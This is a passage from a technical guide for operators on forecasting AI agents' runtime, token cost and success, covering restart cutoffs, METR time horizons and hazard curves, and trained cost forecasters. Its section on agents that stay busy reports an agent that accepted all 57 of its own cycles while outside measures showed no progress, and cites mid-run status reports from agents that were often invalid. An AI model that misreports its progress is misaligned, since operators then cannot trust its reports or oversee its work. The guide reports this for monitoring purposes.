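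Loops that nothing would ever stop seem to be much rarer. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them (0.7%). This counts flaws in code, so it doesn't show how often runs get caught in these loops, and it excludes agents that repeat themselves until they hit a limit.

### Agents that stay busy without progress

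An agent can also do something different at every step and still make no progress. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a production agent system that judged its own work after each cycle. It accepted all 57 evaluated cycles, while measurements from outside the system stayed flat. This is a single case, but a heartbeat, step counter or repetition check would not have detected the stall.

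Asking the agent about its progress is not a reliable alternative. In a small preliminary study in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents' status reports were valid at 94.8% of final checks but only 59.8% of checks during the run. Asking can also end the run. OpenHands, a widely used coding harness, marks a run as finished when the model replies with text and no tool call, as it may when reporting progress.

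Measuring progress from outside works better when the task has a natural measure of progress, but even then an alarm has to allow for long stretches without any. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) divided searches for hard-to-find answers into episodes and checked which ones found new evidence. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of episodes, depending on the agent, found none. An alarm after two or three fruitless searches would therefore interrupt most of the healthy runs. The threshold has to come from the usual number of fruitless steps between useful ones, just as a time threshold comes from the usual gaps. Monitors that read what the agent writes may work better than such counts.

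### When to wait and when to restart

Once a run has gone on longer than usual, the operator can let it continue or start again. The better choice depends on how the hazard of success changes with time. If the hazard rises, as it does when most runs finish at about the same time, a run in progress is closer to success than a new one, so waiting is better. If the hazard is constant, restarting gains nothing. If it falls, a new run has better prospects.

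In the ten-run log, the success rate per minute falls as runs go on. Up to minute 15, four runs succeeded in 111 minutes of combined running time, or 3.6% per minute. After that, one succeeded in 70 minutes, or 1.4% per minute. A run still going just after minute 15 has a 33% chance of success in the next 25 minutes, while a new run has a 40% chance in the same time. If there are enough tokens for both, keeping the old run and starting a new one beside it gives a 60% chance that at least one succeeds in that time, provided that the two are independent.

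An operator can also set a cutoff in advance and restart every run that reaches it or fails before then. The expected time to a success is the average time per attempt divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds:

| Cutoff (minutes) | Average time per attempt | Chance of success | Expected time to a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 10% | 40 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 20% | 29 |
| 9 | 7.8 | 30% | 26 |
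| 15 | 11.1 | 40% | 28 |
| 30 | 17.1 | 53% | 32 |
| 40 | 19.8 | 53% | 37 |

A very short cutoff stops runs that were about to succeed, and a long one spends time on runs that probably won't. The best cutoff here is 9 minutes, but ten runs are too few to distinguish it from 6 or 15. The calculation also assumes that a test reveals each failure as soon as the run ends, and that a new attempt starts from a clean state, which isn't true if the agent has already sent emails or changed a database.

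Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out in 1993 when to restart programs that make random choices. If the distribution of runtimes is known and attempts are independent, no strategy beats using the same cutoff every time, although it may be best never to restart. If the distribution is unknown, they proposed cutoffs of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, in any unit of time. The expected time is then longer than with the best fixed cutoff by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the best expected time.

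Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and their colleagues showed in the late 1990s why restarting can help so much. They found that a program solving a logic puzzle by trial and error usually finished quickly, but occasionally ran thousands of times longer on the same puzzle. In the long runs, a bad choice near the start had led the program into a huge set of dead ends. Restarting with new random choices usually avoided them. A restart may also help an agent that misreads a bug report in its first few steps and then spends an hour on the wrong file, but not if it misreads the report every time.

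### Tasks the agent cannot do

Restarting doesn't help with a task the agent can't do, because every attempt will fail. A log that mixes possible and impossible tasks can hide this. Suppose an agent always finishes half of its tasks, in 5 minutes on average and never more than 10, and can't do the other half at all. By the formula, a 10-minute cutoff reduces the expected time to a success from 45 minutes to 15. But every run that reaches 10 minutes is on an impossible task, so it makes sense to stop the run but not to restart it. The hazard falls because the log mixes tasks, not because some runs went wrong by chance.

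The cutoff should therefore come from repeated runs of the same task, if the log has them. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' data, ten attempts at the same task usually all ended the same way, so a retry would probably not have changed the outcome.

In the study of search agents, unsuccessful runs were twice as long as successful ones, but the last useful evidence came at a similar point in both. After that point, unsuccessful runs continued for 3.0 to 6.1 times as long as successful ones. In 48% to 64% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent never found a document containing the needed evidence. The paper concludes that the queries in those runs would not have found it at any budget. That is a good reason not to continue the same run, but a new run might try different queries, and the study did not test restarts.

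An operator usually doesn't know whether the agent can do a task, but each failed attempt is evidence that it can't. Suppose the agent can do 70% of the tasks in a queue, and succeeds on 60% of its attempts at those. The first attempt at a task has a 42% chance of success. If every earlier attempt has failed, the chance is 29% for the second, 16% for the third and 8% for the fourth. With figures like these, one restart is usually worth trying and a third rarely is, unless the operator changes the instructions, the tools or the model.

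## How success falls as tasks get longer

Operators eventually give an agent a task longer than any in the log. No past run closely matches such a task, so the forecast must be based on how success changed with length among the shorter tasks. Most of the public data on this comes from METR, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, so that the same scale applies to every agent.

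### METR's time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A task's human time is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. An agent then makes six independent runs of each task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. Written in terms of the human time t itself, the curve is

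success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β, where β is the slope. With a slope of 0.8, that factor is 1.74, so even odds at the horizon become 1 to 1.74, or a 36% chance, at twice the horizon. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the same curve predicts an 80% chance of success.

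The horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, not how long the agent will run. METR's agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might take 15 minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours. METR publishes no runtimes because they depend so much on the provider and the setup. An operator who needs to set a deadline still has to use the runtimes in the log.

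An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Current measurements and their uncertainty

When METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling every seven months. Horizons are now too long for METR's task suite to measure precisely. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says the interval is so wide because the suite has few very long tasks, often with guessed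 human completion times, and the best agents now solve nearly all the tasks in the suite. METR has warned since May that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task length is doubling every 3.6 months. The work-week estimate is secondhand and has no uncertainty interval, so it is best read as "tens of hours".

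Horizon estimates also depend on the analyst's choices. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models after moving from 170 tasks to 228. The new horizons generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide enough to allow large changes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reanalyzed METR's public data and estimated GPT-5's horizon at 121 minutes on the old suite and 241 minutes on the new one. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a fitting mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

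Human times are also uncertain. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that including the failed ones raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If human times were systematically off by as much as they usually vary between people, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

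The range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon makes the uncertainty look worse for an operator than it is. Zhao's fit gives the model a slope of about 0.6, which is shallow enough that even a large change in the horizon changes success only moderately. With that slope, a horizon of 5.3 hours implies 44% success on an eight-hour task, and a horizon of 66 hours implies 78%. That range is still too wide for planning a single run, but it rules out near-certain failure.

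### Ord's half-life

METR chose the logistic curve as a convenient fit, without a theory of why agents fail. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed one. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the hazard of failure, counted per minute of human time instead of clock time, stays the same throughout a task. Success then falls the way a radioactive sample decays:

success = 0.5^(t/h)

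The 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25% and 90% becomes 81%. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × ln(p) / ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

We would expect a constant hazard if a long task is a chain of small steps, each with its own risk, and one failed step ruins the whole task. A constant hazard would also mean that agents rarely recover from their mistakes. Ord's evidence for it was that the constant-hazard curve, which has one parameter to fit, matched METR's 2025 data about as well as the logistic curve, which has two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, while a constant hazard predicts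 0.32, and Ord considered the difference within the noise.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes. The two curves agree there and separate on either side:

| Human time of task | Constant hazard | Logistic curve, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 75% |
| 60 minutes | 71% | 64% |
| 120 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 240 minutes | 25% | 36% |
| 480 minutes | 6% | 25% |
| 960 minutes | 0.4% | 16% |

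The 80% horizon is about 39 minutes with a constant hazard and about 21 minutes on the logistic curve. The constant hazard predicts higher success rates than the logistic curve for short tasks, but much lower ones for long tasks. Between 60 and 240 minutes the curves differ by at most about 11 points, and an operator would need a few hundred tasks to tell them apart. At 960 minutes the success rate predicted by the logistic curve is forty times the rate predicted by the constant hazard.

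### Evidence for a declining hazard

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour ones. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would be only 0.4%, because 12 hours is eight 90-minute half-lives. Ord gave this prediction as 6.25%, which makes the gap look much smaller than it is.

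In a January 2026 blog post, Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to both people and agents. Its formula is success = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale and κ the shape. A shape of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower shape means it declines. According to Zhao, Hamilton found a shape of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. On tasks twice as long as the 50% horizon, those shapes give about 41% success for people and 27% to 35% for the models, compared with 25% under a constant hazard.

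Ord changed position the following month, concluding that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". One possible explanation is that an agent is most likely to go wrong at the start, when it can misread the instructions or choose the wrong approach, and a run that gets past that point may be fairly safe. If so, an operator should worry less about long tasks and pay most attention to the first few minutes of a run.

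### Why the curve cannot settle the question

The same curve can appear even if the hazard is constant within every task. For example, at every length, half the tasks might be easy for the agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half might be hard, with a half-life of 40 minutes.

| Human time of task | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Logistic curve, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 59% | 78% | 75% |
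| 60 minutes | 92% | 35% | 64% | 64% |
| 120 minutes | 84% | 13% | 48% | 50% |
| 240 minutes | 71% | 2% | 36% | 36% |
| 480 minutes | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

The agent succeeds 24% less often on two-hour tasks than on one-hour tasks, but only 10% less often on five-hour tasks than on four-hour tasks. The second drop is smaller because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks by four hours, so its remaining successes are on easy tasks, where the risk was low from the first minute. This change in the mix of tasks makes the risk seem to fade with length. Mixing possible and impossible tasks in a log misleads an operator about restarts in the same way.

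Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao later proved when it holds. A mix of two kinds of task only approximates the logistic curve, but constant-hazard tasks with a suitable range of difficulties reproduce it exactly if its slope is 1 or less. Tasks whose hazard rises can also reproduce it if they differ enough in difficulty. In Zhao's model, each task follows a Weibull curve of shape k, where k is below 1 if the hazard falls during the task and above 1 if it rises. A logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any k of β or more, so a slope of 0.8 rules out only values of k below 0.8, where the hazard falls steeply. Adding more tasks would make the curve more precise but wouldn't narrow the range of possible k.

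The mixture of easy and hard tasks also changes what an 80% horizon means. In the example, the agent succeeds on 80% of all tasks that are about 26 minutes long. But the 80% horizon is 155 minutes for easy tasks and 13 minutes for hard ones, so 26 minutes isn't the horizon for either kind. Zhao notes Jonas Moss's February 2026 estimate that allowing for such differences changes METR's 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

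### What a second run adds

Repeated runs of the same task show how much the chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. If it always succeeded on half of the tasks and never on the rest, both runs would succeed 50% of the time. A single run per task would show 50% success in both cases.

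Zhao turned this into a test. When a task has a constant hazard, two successful runs are exactly as likely as one success on a task twice as long, because doubling the length squares the chance. That remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks. In the mixture above, the chance of two successes at 120 minutes is the average of 0.84² and 0.125², or 36%, which is also the success rate at 240 minutes. With a rising hazard, the two-success rate matches single-run success on tasks less than twice as long, and with a falling hazard, on tasks more than twice as long. For an agent with a 120-minute horizon and a slope of 0.8:

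| Hazard within a task | Shape k | Both of two runs succeed at 120 minutes | Same as one run at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 33% | 285 minutes |
| Constant | 1 | 36% | 240 minutes |
| Rising | 2 | 43% | 170 minutes |

More agreement between runs points to a rising hazard. With a rising hazard, success on any one task drops sharply around some length. Because the overall curve is gentle, that length must vary widely between tasks. At two hours, most tasks are then either well short of their drop or well past it, so both runs of a task tend to end the same way.

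An operator can calculate the two-success rate from an ordinary log. For a task with y successes in n runs, it is y(y − 1) / (n(n − 1)), so four successes in six runs give 12/30, or 40%. Squaring the success rate would give 44%, which is too high because it also pairs each run with itself. METR's description of GPT-5 allows a rough check. If GPT-5 always succeeds on a third of the tasks near its horizon and succeeds half the time on average on another third, two runs of the same task both succeed at least 42% of the time, close to the table's row for a rising hazard.

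### The reanalysis of METR's data

Zhao applied the test to METR's two public data sets, the older with 33 usable models and the newer with 20. For each model, the test measures the distance between the one-run and two-run curves in doublings of task length. A distance of 1 means the hazard is constant, a smaller distance means it rises, and a larger distance means it falls.

No model showed a falling hazard. In none of the main analyses did any model's 95% interval lie entirely above 1. For the strongest models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below 1:

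| Runs and tasks compared | Older data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

In the older data, for example, GPT-5's distance was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. GPT-5 was about as likely to succeed twice in a row as to succeed once on a task 1.2 times as long.

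The second row compares runs that started at different times, because runs launched together may share a fault, such as a broken server. They would then fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, and the hazard would seem to rise. The comparison removes most of that problem, and the result for the older data still holds. The last row is more troubling because, when Zhao restricted the newer data to tasks that METR had timed with people, every interval included 1 or lay above it. Smaller samples widen intervals, but the estimates also moved toward 1, and Zhao could not establish why.

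All of this depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent once the task's difficulty is accounted for. Difficulty must vary as much among short tasks as among long ones, which is doubtful if METR's short and long tasks come from different sources. The logistic curve must be the right shape, and METR's decisions about which runs to repeat or exclude must be unrelated to the results of those runs. The two data sets share 155 tasks, so the newer one doesn't independently confirm the older one.

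The reanalysis therefore removes the main evidence for a declining hazard and moderately supports a rising one in 2025 models. The apparent rise has two possible explanations. Mistakes may pile up during a run until the agent can't recover, or a four-hour task may be more than twice as hard for an agent as a two-hour task from the first minute.

Using the same data, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that the 50% horizon for succeeding on four attempts out of four was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding on a single attempt. The constant hazard assumed by the half-life model would have made it four times shorter. An operator who runs the same job every night can thus expect somewhat longer streaks of success than the model implies.

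### Tasks longer than any in the log

For a new task from the same general mix of work, the operator can use the overall curve without settling the dispute about its cause. Suppose the log shows 50% success on two-hour tasks and contains nothing longer, and the queue has an eight-hour task. Zhao's slopes for the ten strongest models in METR's newer data range from about 0.6 to 1.0. Combined with the operator's 50%, those slopes give the eight-hour task a 20% to 30% chance of success. Assuming a constant hazard gives 6%, but that requires all two-hour tasks to be equally hard, which repeated runs contradict.

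That forecast uses a slope fitted to someone else's tasks, but a slope fitted only to short tasks could be worse. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose steadily outside that range. An operator whose log covers only tasks of that length would see success barely fall as tasks got longer, and might conclude that the agent can handle a full day's work.

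Borrowing METR's level of success, as well as its slope, is riskier still. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should complete more than 80% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which reports on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that 80% horizons on METR's scale are 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. The exact ratios are unreliable because Naam extrapolated the METR figures from other benchmark scores. Some runs in which a person stepped in might also have succeeded anyway. But a large gap is to be expected, since real work often depends on context that the agent lacks, and benchmark tasks don't. The kind of work matters as much as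 its length. OpenAI's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

The hazard within a task does matter when the operator wants to make a familiar job bigger. Say an agent succeeds 90% of the time at converting 50 files to a new format, and the next job has 100 files. A constant hazard predicts 81% success, a hazard with shape 2 predicts 66%, and one with shape 0.8 predicts 83%. The overall curve can't show which hazard is right, because it compares different tasks rather than the same task at two lengths. Repeated runs at one length help only if the first half of a long task is as risky as a separate task half as long, and METR's data can't show whether that's true either.

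The operator can find out whether the hazard is constant or rising by running the job at several sizes, each with its own test. At 50, 100 and 200 files, success would be 90%, 81% and 66% under a constant hazard, and 90%, 66% and 19% under a hazard with shape 2. Twenty runs at 100 files would give about 16 successes or about 13, which are too close to distinguish the two hazards. Twenty runs at 200 files would give about 13 or about 4, so it is better to test sizes that are far apart. Zhao suggests also planting a mistake partway through some runs to see whether the agent recovers from it or builds on it.

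If the files don't depend on each other, the operator doesn't need the extrapolation. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and in the same way, two batches of 50 files are two runs of a job the log already covers. The operator can test each batch and rerun only those that fail.

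## Tests of models that forecast duration and cost

To forecast a task that has no earlier runs, an operator can train a model on runs of other tasks. The fair test of such a model uses held-out tasks, which have no runs in the training data. *TokenCast* has the most detailed test of this kind for agents, but it forecasts tokens, not minutes. Its data are 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models in two harnesses. The tasks are 144 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and 32 each of search questions, exam questions and questions about long documents.

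### Why early context costs more than once

Resending the conversation with every call can account for nearly all of a run's tokens. In one of *TokenCast*'s examples, an agent answered a question about a long document in its first call, which used about 130,000 input tokens. It then tried to save the answer under a file name that was already taken. Fixing that and checking the result took five more calls, each of which resent the document, bringing the run's total to 787,465 tokens.

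To forecast such totals, the method divides a run into segments of one or more calls and describes each segment with three numbers: the number of calls (n), the growth in the conversation (g), and the cost beyond reading the starting conversation n times (b). If the conversation is L tokens long when the segment begins, the segment costs nL + b.

When a second segment follows, the conversation has already grown to L + g₁, so the second segment costs n₂(L + g₁) + b₂. Adding the first segment's cost gives the rule for joining them:

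total = (n₁ + n₂)L + b₁ + b₂ + n₂g₁

Suppose the conversation starts at 10,000 tokens. The first segment has three calls, and each writes 200 tokens and lengthens the conversation by 1,000, including those 200. The inputs are 10,000, 11,000 and 12,000 tokens, so the segment uses 33,600 tokens of input and output. That is 3,600 more than three inputs of 10,000, so b₁ is 3,600. The conversation grows by 3,000 tokens, so g₁ is 3,000. The second segment has two calls, with inputs of 13,000 and 15,000 tokens and 500 tokens of output each. It uses 29,000 tokens, which is 3,000 more than two inputs of 13,000, so b₂ is 3,000. The rule gives 50,000 + 3,600 + 3,000 + 6,000 = 62,600 tokens, the same as adding 33,600 and 29,000.

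The 6,000 tokens come from rereading the first segment's 3,000 tokens in each of the two later calls. If 20 calls had followed instead, the rereading would have added 60,000. The rule includes this rereading in the forecast as soon as the agent opens a large file.

### Revising the forecast during a run

After each call, the tokens used so far are known, so the method forecasts only the rest. It makes two forecasts using sets of decision trees fitted to past runs. One set predicts the remaining tokens directly. The other predicts the tokens in the next segment and the tokens after it, and the method joins these predictions with the rule. A further model, trained on the errors of earlier forecasts, combines the two forecasts.

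For GPT-5.4's bug fixes, the direct forecast's error before a run started was 82% of the history median's, compared with 87% for the joined forecast. After calls had completed, the joined forecast was better, at 66% compared with 72%. Combining the two reduced the error slightly further, to 80% before the start and 62% after calls had completed. The most informative signs after a call were the size of its input, the number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list, and how many calls had passed without progress. Computing all the forecasts for one run took 33 milliseconds in total.

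In one bug fix, the forecast before the start was that the run would use 195,000 tokens in total. The forecast rose to 282,000 when a check failed at the 14th call, then fell to 252,000 when the agent found a workaround in the next call. The run used 243,000. The agent had already used 151,000 by the time of the workaround, so the forecast for the rest of the run was 101,000 tokens, compared with the 92,000 it actually used. Those 92,000 tokens, more than a third of the total, all went to reviewing and submitting a fix that already worked.

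### Results by moment of forecast

*TokenCast* compares the method with four others: the agent's own forecast and three methods for predicting the length of a single reply, adapted to whole runs. The table shows the method's average difference from the best of those four, over four kinds of task and six models.

| Moment | What is forecast | Error compared with the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | The whole run | 2.2% higher |
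| Before a call | That call | 1.9% lower |
| During a call | That call | 30.4% lower |
| After a call | The rest of the run | 27.8% lower |

The paper's headline figure, a 14.5% reduction, is the average of these four rows. An operator can mostly ignore the middle two, because operators don't usually plan a queue around the cost of one call. The comparison of forecasts made before a run starts is harder on the paper's method than it looks. It uses whichever rival turned out best for each model and kind of task, while an operator has to choose a method before seeing the results.

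Forecasts improve during a run, but the rest of the run still isn't easy to forecast. For GPT-5.4's bug fixes, the average miss fell from 144,000 tokens before the start to 80,000 after calls had completed. The average amount left to forecast also fell, from 476,000 tokens to 286,000, so the miss as a share of that amount fell only from 30% to 28%. On search questions, the share fell from 64% to 56%. When the history median was used instead of the method, the share on the same bug fixes rose from 38% to 45%.

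### History median, self-forecast and trained model

The appendices of *TokenCast* contain the most direct test so far of judgment against the log. For each of the 24 combinations of model and task type, they give the average error of the history median, the agent's self-forecast and the trained model. Dividing by the history median's error and averaging over the six models gives this table, where lower is better and 1 would match the history median:

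| Tasks | Self-forecast, before the start | Trained model, before the start | Self-forecast, after calls | Trained model, after calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Search questions | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Exam questions | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Long documents | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.59 |

Before a run started, the agent and the trained model were about equally accurate. Both beat the history median in all 24 combinations, by about a fifth on average, and the agent beat the trained model in 13. The agent could look through the files before answering but had no log of past runs, while the trained model had the log but saw only the task's text and settings. Nobody has tested an agent with both the files and the log, which seems the obvious next step. Once a run is under way, the trained model is much more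 accurate than the agent, because it learns from past runs how much a failed check or a stalled to-do list usually adds to a run's duration or cost.

The self-forecasts did better than the earlier experiments suggested. With the best correlation that Bai and colleagues found, a self-forecast could improve on a constant forecast by only about 8%. Most of the models here are newer, and the prompt asked explicitly for a median, which may have helped.

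The history median in this test is weaker than the one many operators have, because it comes from the same model's runs on *other* tasks of the same type and so gives every bug fix the same forecast. The long-document figures also need some caution. DeepSeek's median run on those tasks used 524,000 tokens in one harness and 1,031,000 in the other, so no single forecast for both could have had the reported average error of 61,500 tokens. The researchers presumably used a separate median for each harness. Leaving those tasks out changes the averages for forecasts made before a run starts by less than a percentage point.

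### What one earlier run is worth

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, tested how much a single earlier run of the same task helps in forecasting. Smékal used one model, Kimi K3, on five bug-fixing tasks. Each task was written in 12 ways, from a full specification to a pasted error log, and each version was run 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 2,700 runs.

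The forecasting method learns from four tasks which versions and effort levels tend to be expensive. It then runs the fifth task once, as a cheap probe, to find its general level of cost. Without this probe, the median error for the other versions and effort levels was 161%. One probe, costing 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%, and ten probes to 25%. To cover the actual cost in 90% of settings, an operator would have to multiply the forecast by 1.9 after one probe and by 1.7 after ten.

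The 161% is a weak baseline because four tasks are too few to serve as a history. The agent also solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so the results may not apply to tasks that it often fails. But the first probe helped much more than the next nine, so a trial run is probably worth its price before a large batch of similar jobs. The forecasts are for a setting's average cost, and single runs typically differ from that average by a factor of about 1.3.

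Reducing a prompt from a full specification to a bare user story also raised the cost by 30% on average, and by 115% on one task. Old runs are therefore likely to be a less reliable guide after an operator rewrites a prompt.

### Turning past errors into an interval

Split conformal prediction can turn any of these forecasts into an interval. One part of the log is used to build the forecaster, and the rest to measure its errors. If the forecaster is a person or an agent that has never seen the log, the whole log can be used to measure errors.

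Suppose an operator has 19 finished runs with a forecast for each, and divides every actual runtime by its forecast. From smallest to largest, the ratios are 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.6 and 5.0. The next run's ratio could fall below all of them, above all of them, or in any of the 18 gaps between them. These 20 positions are equally likely if the new run is like the old ones. Eighteen of them are below the 18th smallest ratio, so there is a 90% chance that the next ratio will be at most 2.6. If the new forecast is 30 minutes, the 90% upper bound is 78 minutes.

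For other numbers of runs, the rank is 0.9 × (number of runs + 1), rounded up. A 95% bound from the same 19 runs would use the largest ratio and come to 150 minutes. A 99% bound needs at least 99 runs. The method is close to what Flyvbjerg's planners do with overruns on past projects. It works even with a bad forecaster, but the intervals will be wide.

The bound depends on the assumption that past and coming runs are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 20 ratios was equally likely. A new model or a switch to bigger tasks breaks this assumption. So does a log in which ten of the 19 runs repeat one task, because forecasts for those runs tend to miss in the same direction. Using one run per task is safer. A run that the operator killed has no known ratio, but placing it at the top of the list keeps the bound conservative.

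Even when the assumption holds, the 90% coverage is an average over kinds of task, so the bound may be too loose for short tasks and too tight for long ones. It is also an average over possible logs, so with only 19 ratios, the true coverage of a particular bound could easily be anywhere between 74% and 99%. A hundred past forecasts would narrow that range a good deal.

*TokenCast* calibrates its intervals in a similar way, by widening them according to the misses on a separate group of tasks. On 48 tasks that GPT-5.4 ran many times, *TokenCast*'s 90% intervals before the start contained the outcome 82.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the agents' own 90% intervals. After calls had completed, the figures were 91.2% and 77.0%. *TokenCast*'s better coverage before the start came from intervals about twice as wide as the agents', averaging 752,500 tokens. The comparison was uneven because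 the agents' intervals were uncalibrated, and an operator could widen them by the same method.

### Stopping runs that will exceed the budget

Acting on a forecast made during a run can save tokens. *TokenCast* replayed 288 recorded bug-fixing runs under seven token budgets. The usual policy stops a run when it reaches the budget. The forecasting policy stops it once the tokens already used plus those forecast for the rest of the run exceed the budget, so it uses fewer tokens on runs that would not have finished within the budget.

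The forecasting policy used 21.3% fewer tokens on average, and the same share of runs finished. The saving was 34.6% under the tightest budget, which only 30% of runs could meet, but just 7.8% under the loosest.

The replay measured only whether runs reached their recorded end. GPT-5.4 solved 36% to 41% of these bug-fixing tasks, depending on the harness, so many runs that reached their end had not solved the task. A policy that also recognized these failures could save more. Asking the agent for a new forecast after every call was worse than having no forecast, because the questions alone used an average of 166,000 tokens per run.

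### From tokens to money

Total tokens are also an imperfect guide to cost, because prices differ by type of token. Providers cache recently read input and charge less to read it again. In Smékal's runs, output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), which describes a tool for running agents when electricity is cleaner, reports OpenAI's prices for GPT-5-class models. Cached input costs a tenth as much as ordinary input and output costs six times as much as ordinary input, so one output token costs the same as 60 cached input tokens.

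A method could forecast total tokens well and still get the cost badly wrong, because new input, cached input and output have different prices and their shares vary. Bai and colleagues found that input dominated the cost even with caching. It is safer to forecast the three separately and multiply each by its price.

### Forecasts of runtime

Nobody seems to have published a held-out test of a trained model that forecasts agents' runtimes. The nearest is a test on simpler computing jobs. Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, timed jobs that train a language or vision model or have one produce output. In the cleanest part of the study, they forecast how long two small models would take to generate text under 16 held-out combinations of settings:

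| Forecaster | Average miss | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Median of past jobs | 667 ms | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no examples | 271 ms | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, five past jobs | 89 ms | 8% |
| Random forest fitted to 32 past jobs | 60 ms | 5% |

The difference between the last two rows is within the margin of error, so with five lines from the log as examples, a strong model was about as accurate as a fitted formula. This is encouraging for agents, which had no log when they forecast their own runtimes. But two smaller models guessed 90% and 99% too low without examples, and were still off by more than half with them. On one kind of training job, the five examples raised Claude's error from 27% to 39%.

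Agent runs are harder to predict than the jobs Molakalapalli and colleagues timed. When the researchers reran the same job, its running time typically changed by about 3%, while repeated agent runs differ far more. The timings also exclude the wait for a free machine.

*AgentDecarbonizer* forecasts how long agents will run. A small language model divides the task into phases, estimates the duration of each cautiously and adds up the estimates. The tool then adjusts the total as the run proceeds. The estimate was longer than the actual time for all six workloads tested, so every workload met its deadline. Six workloads are too few to show that the method is safe, since a method that underestimated a quarter of runtimes would still have an 18% chance of passing all six tests. The paper doesn't report the average error, and the shorter workloads finished well ahead of their estimates.

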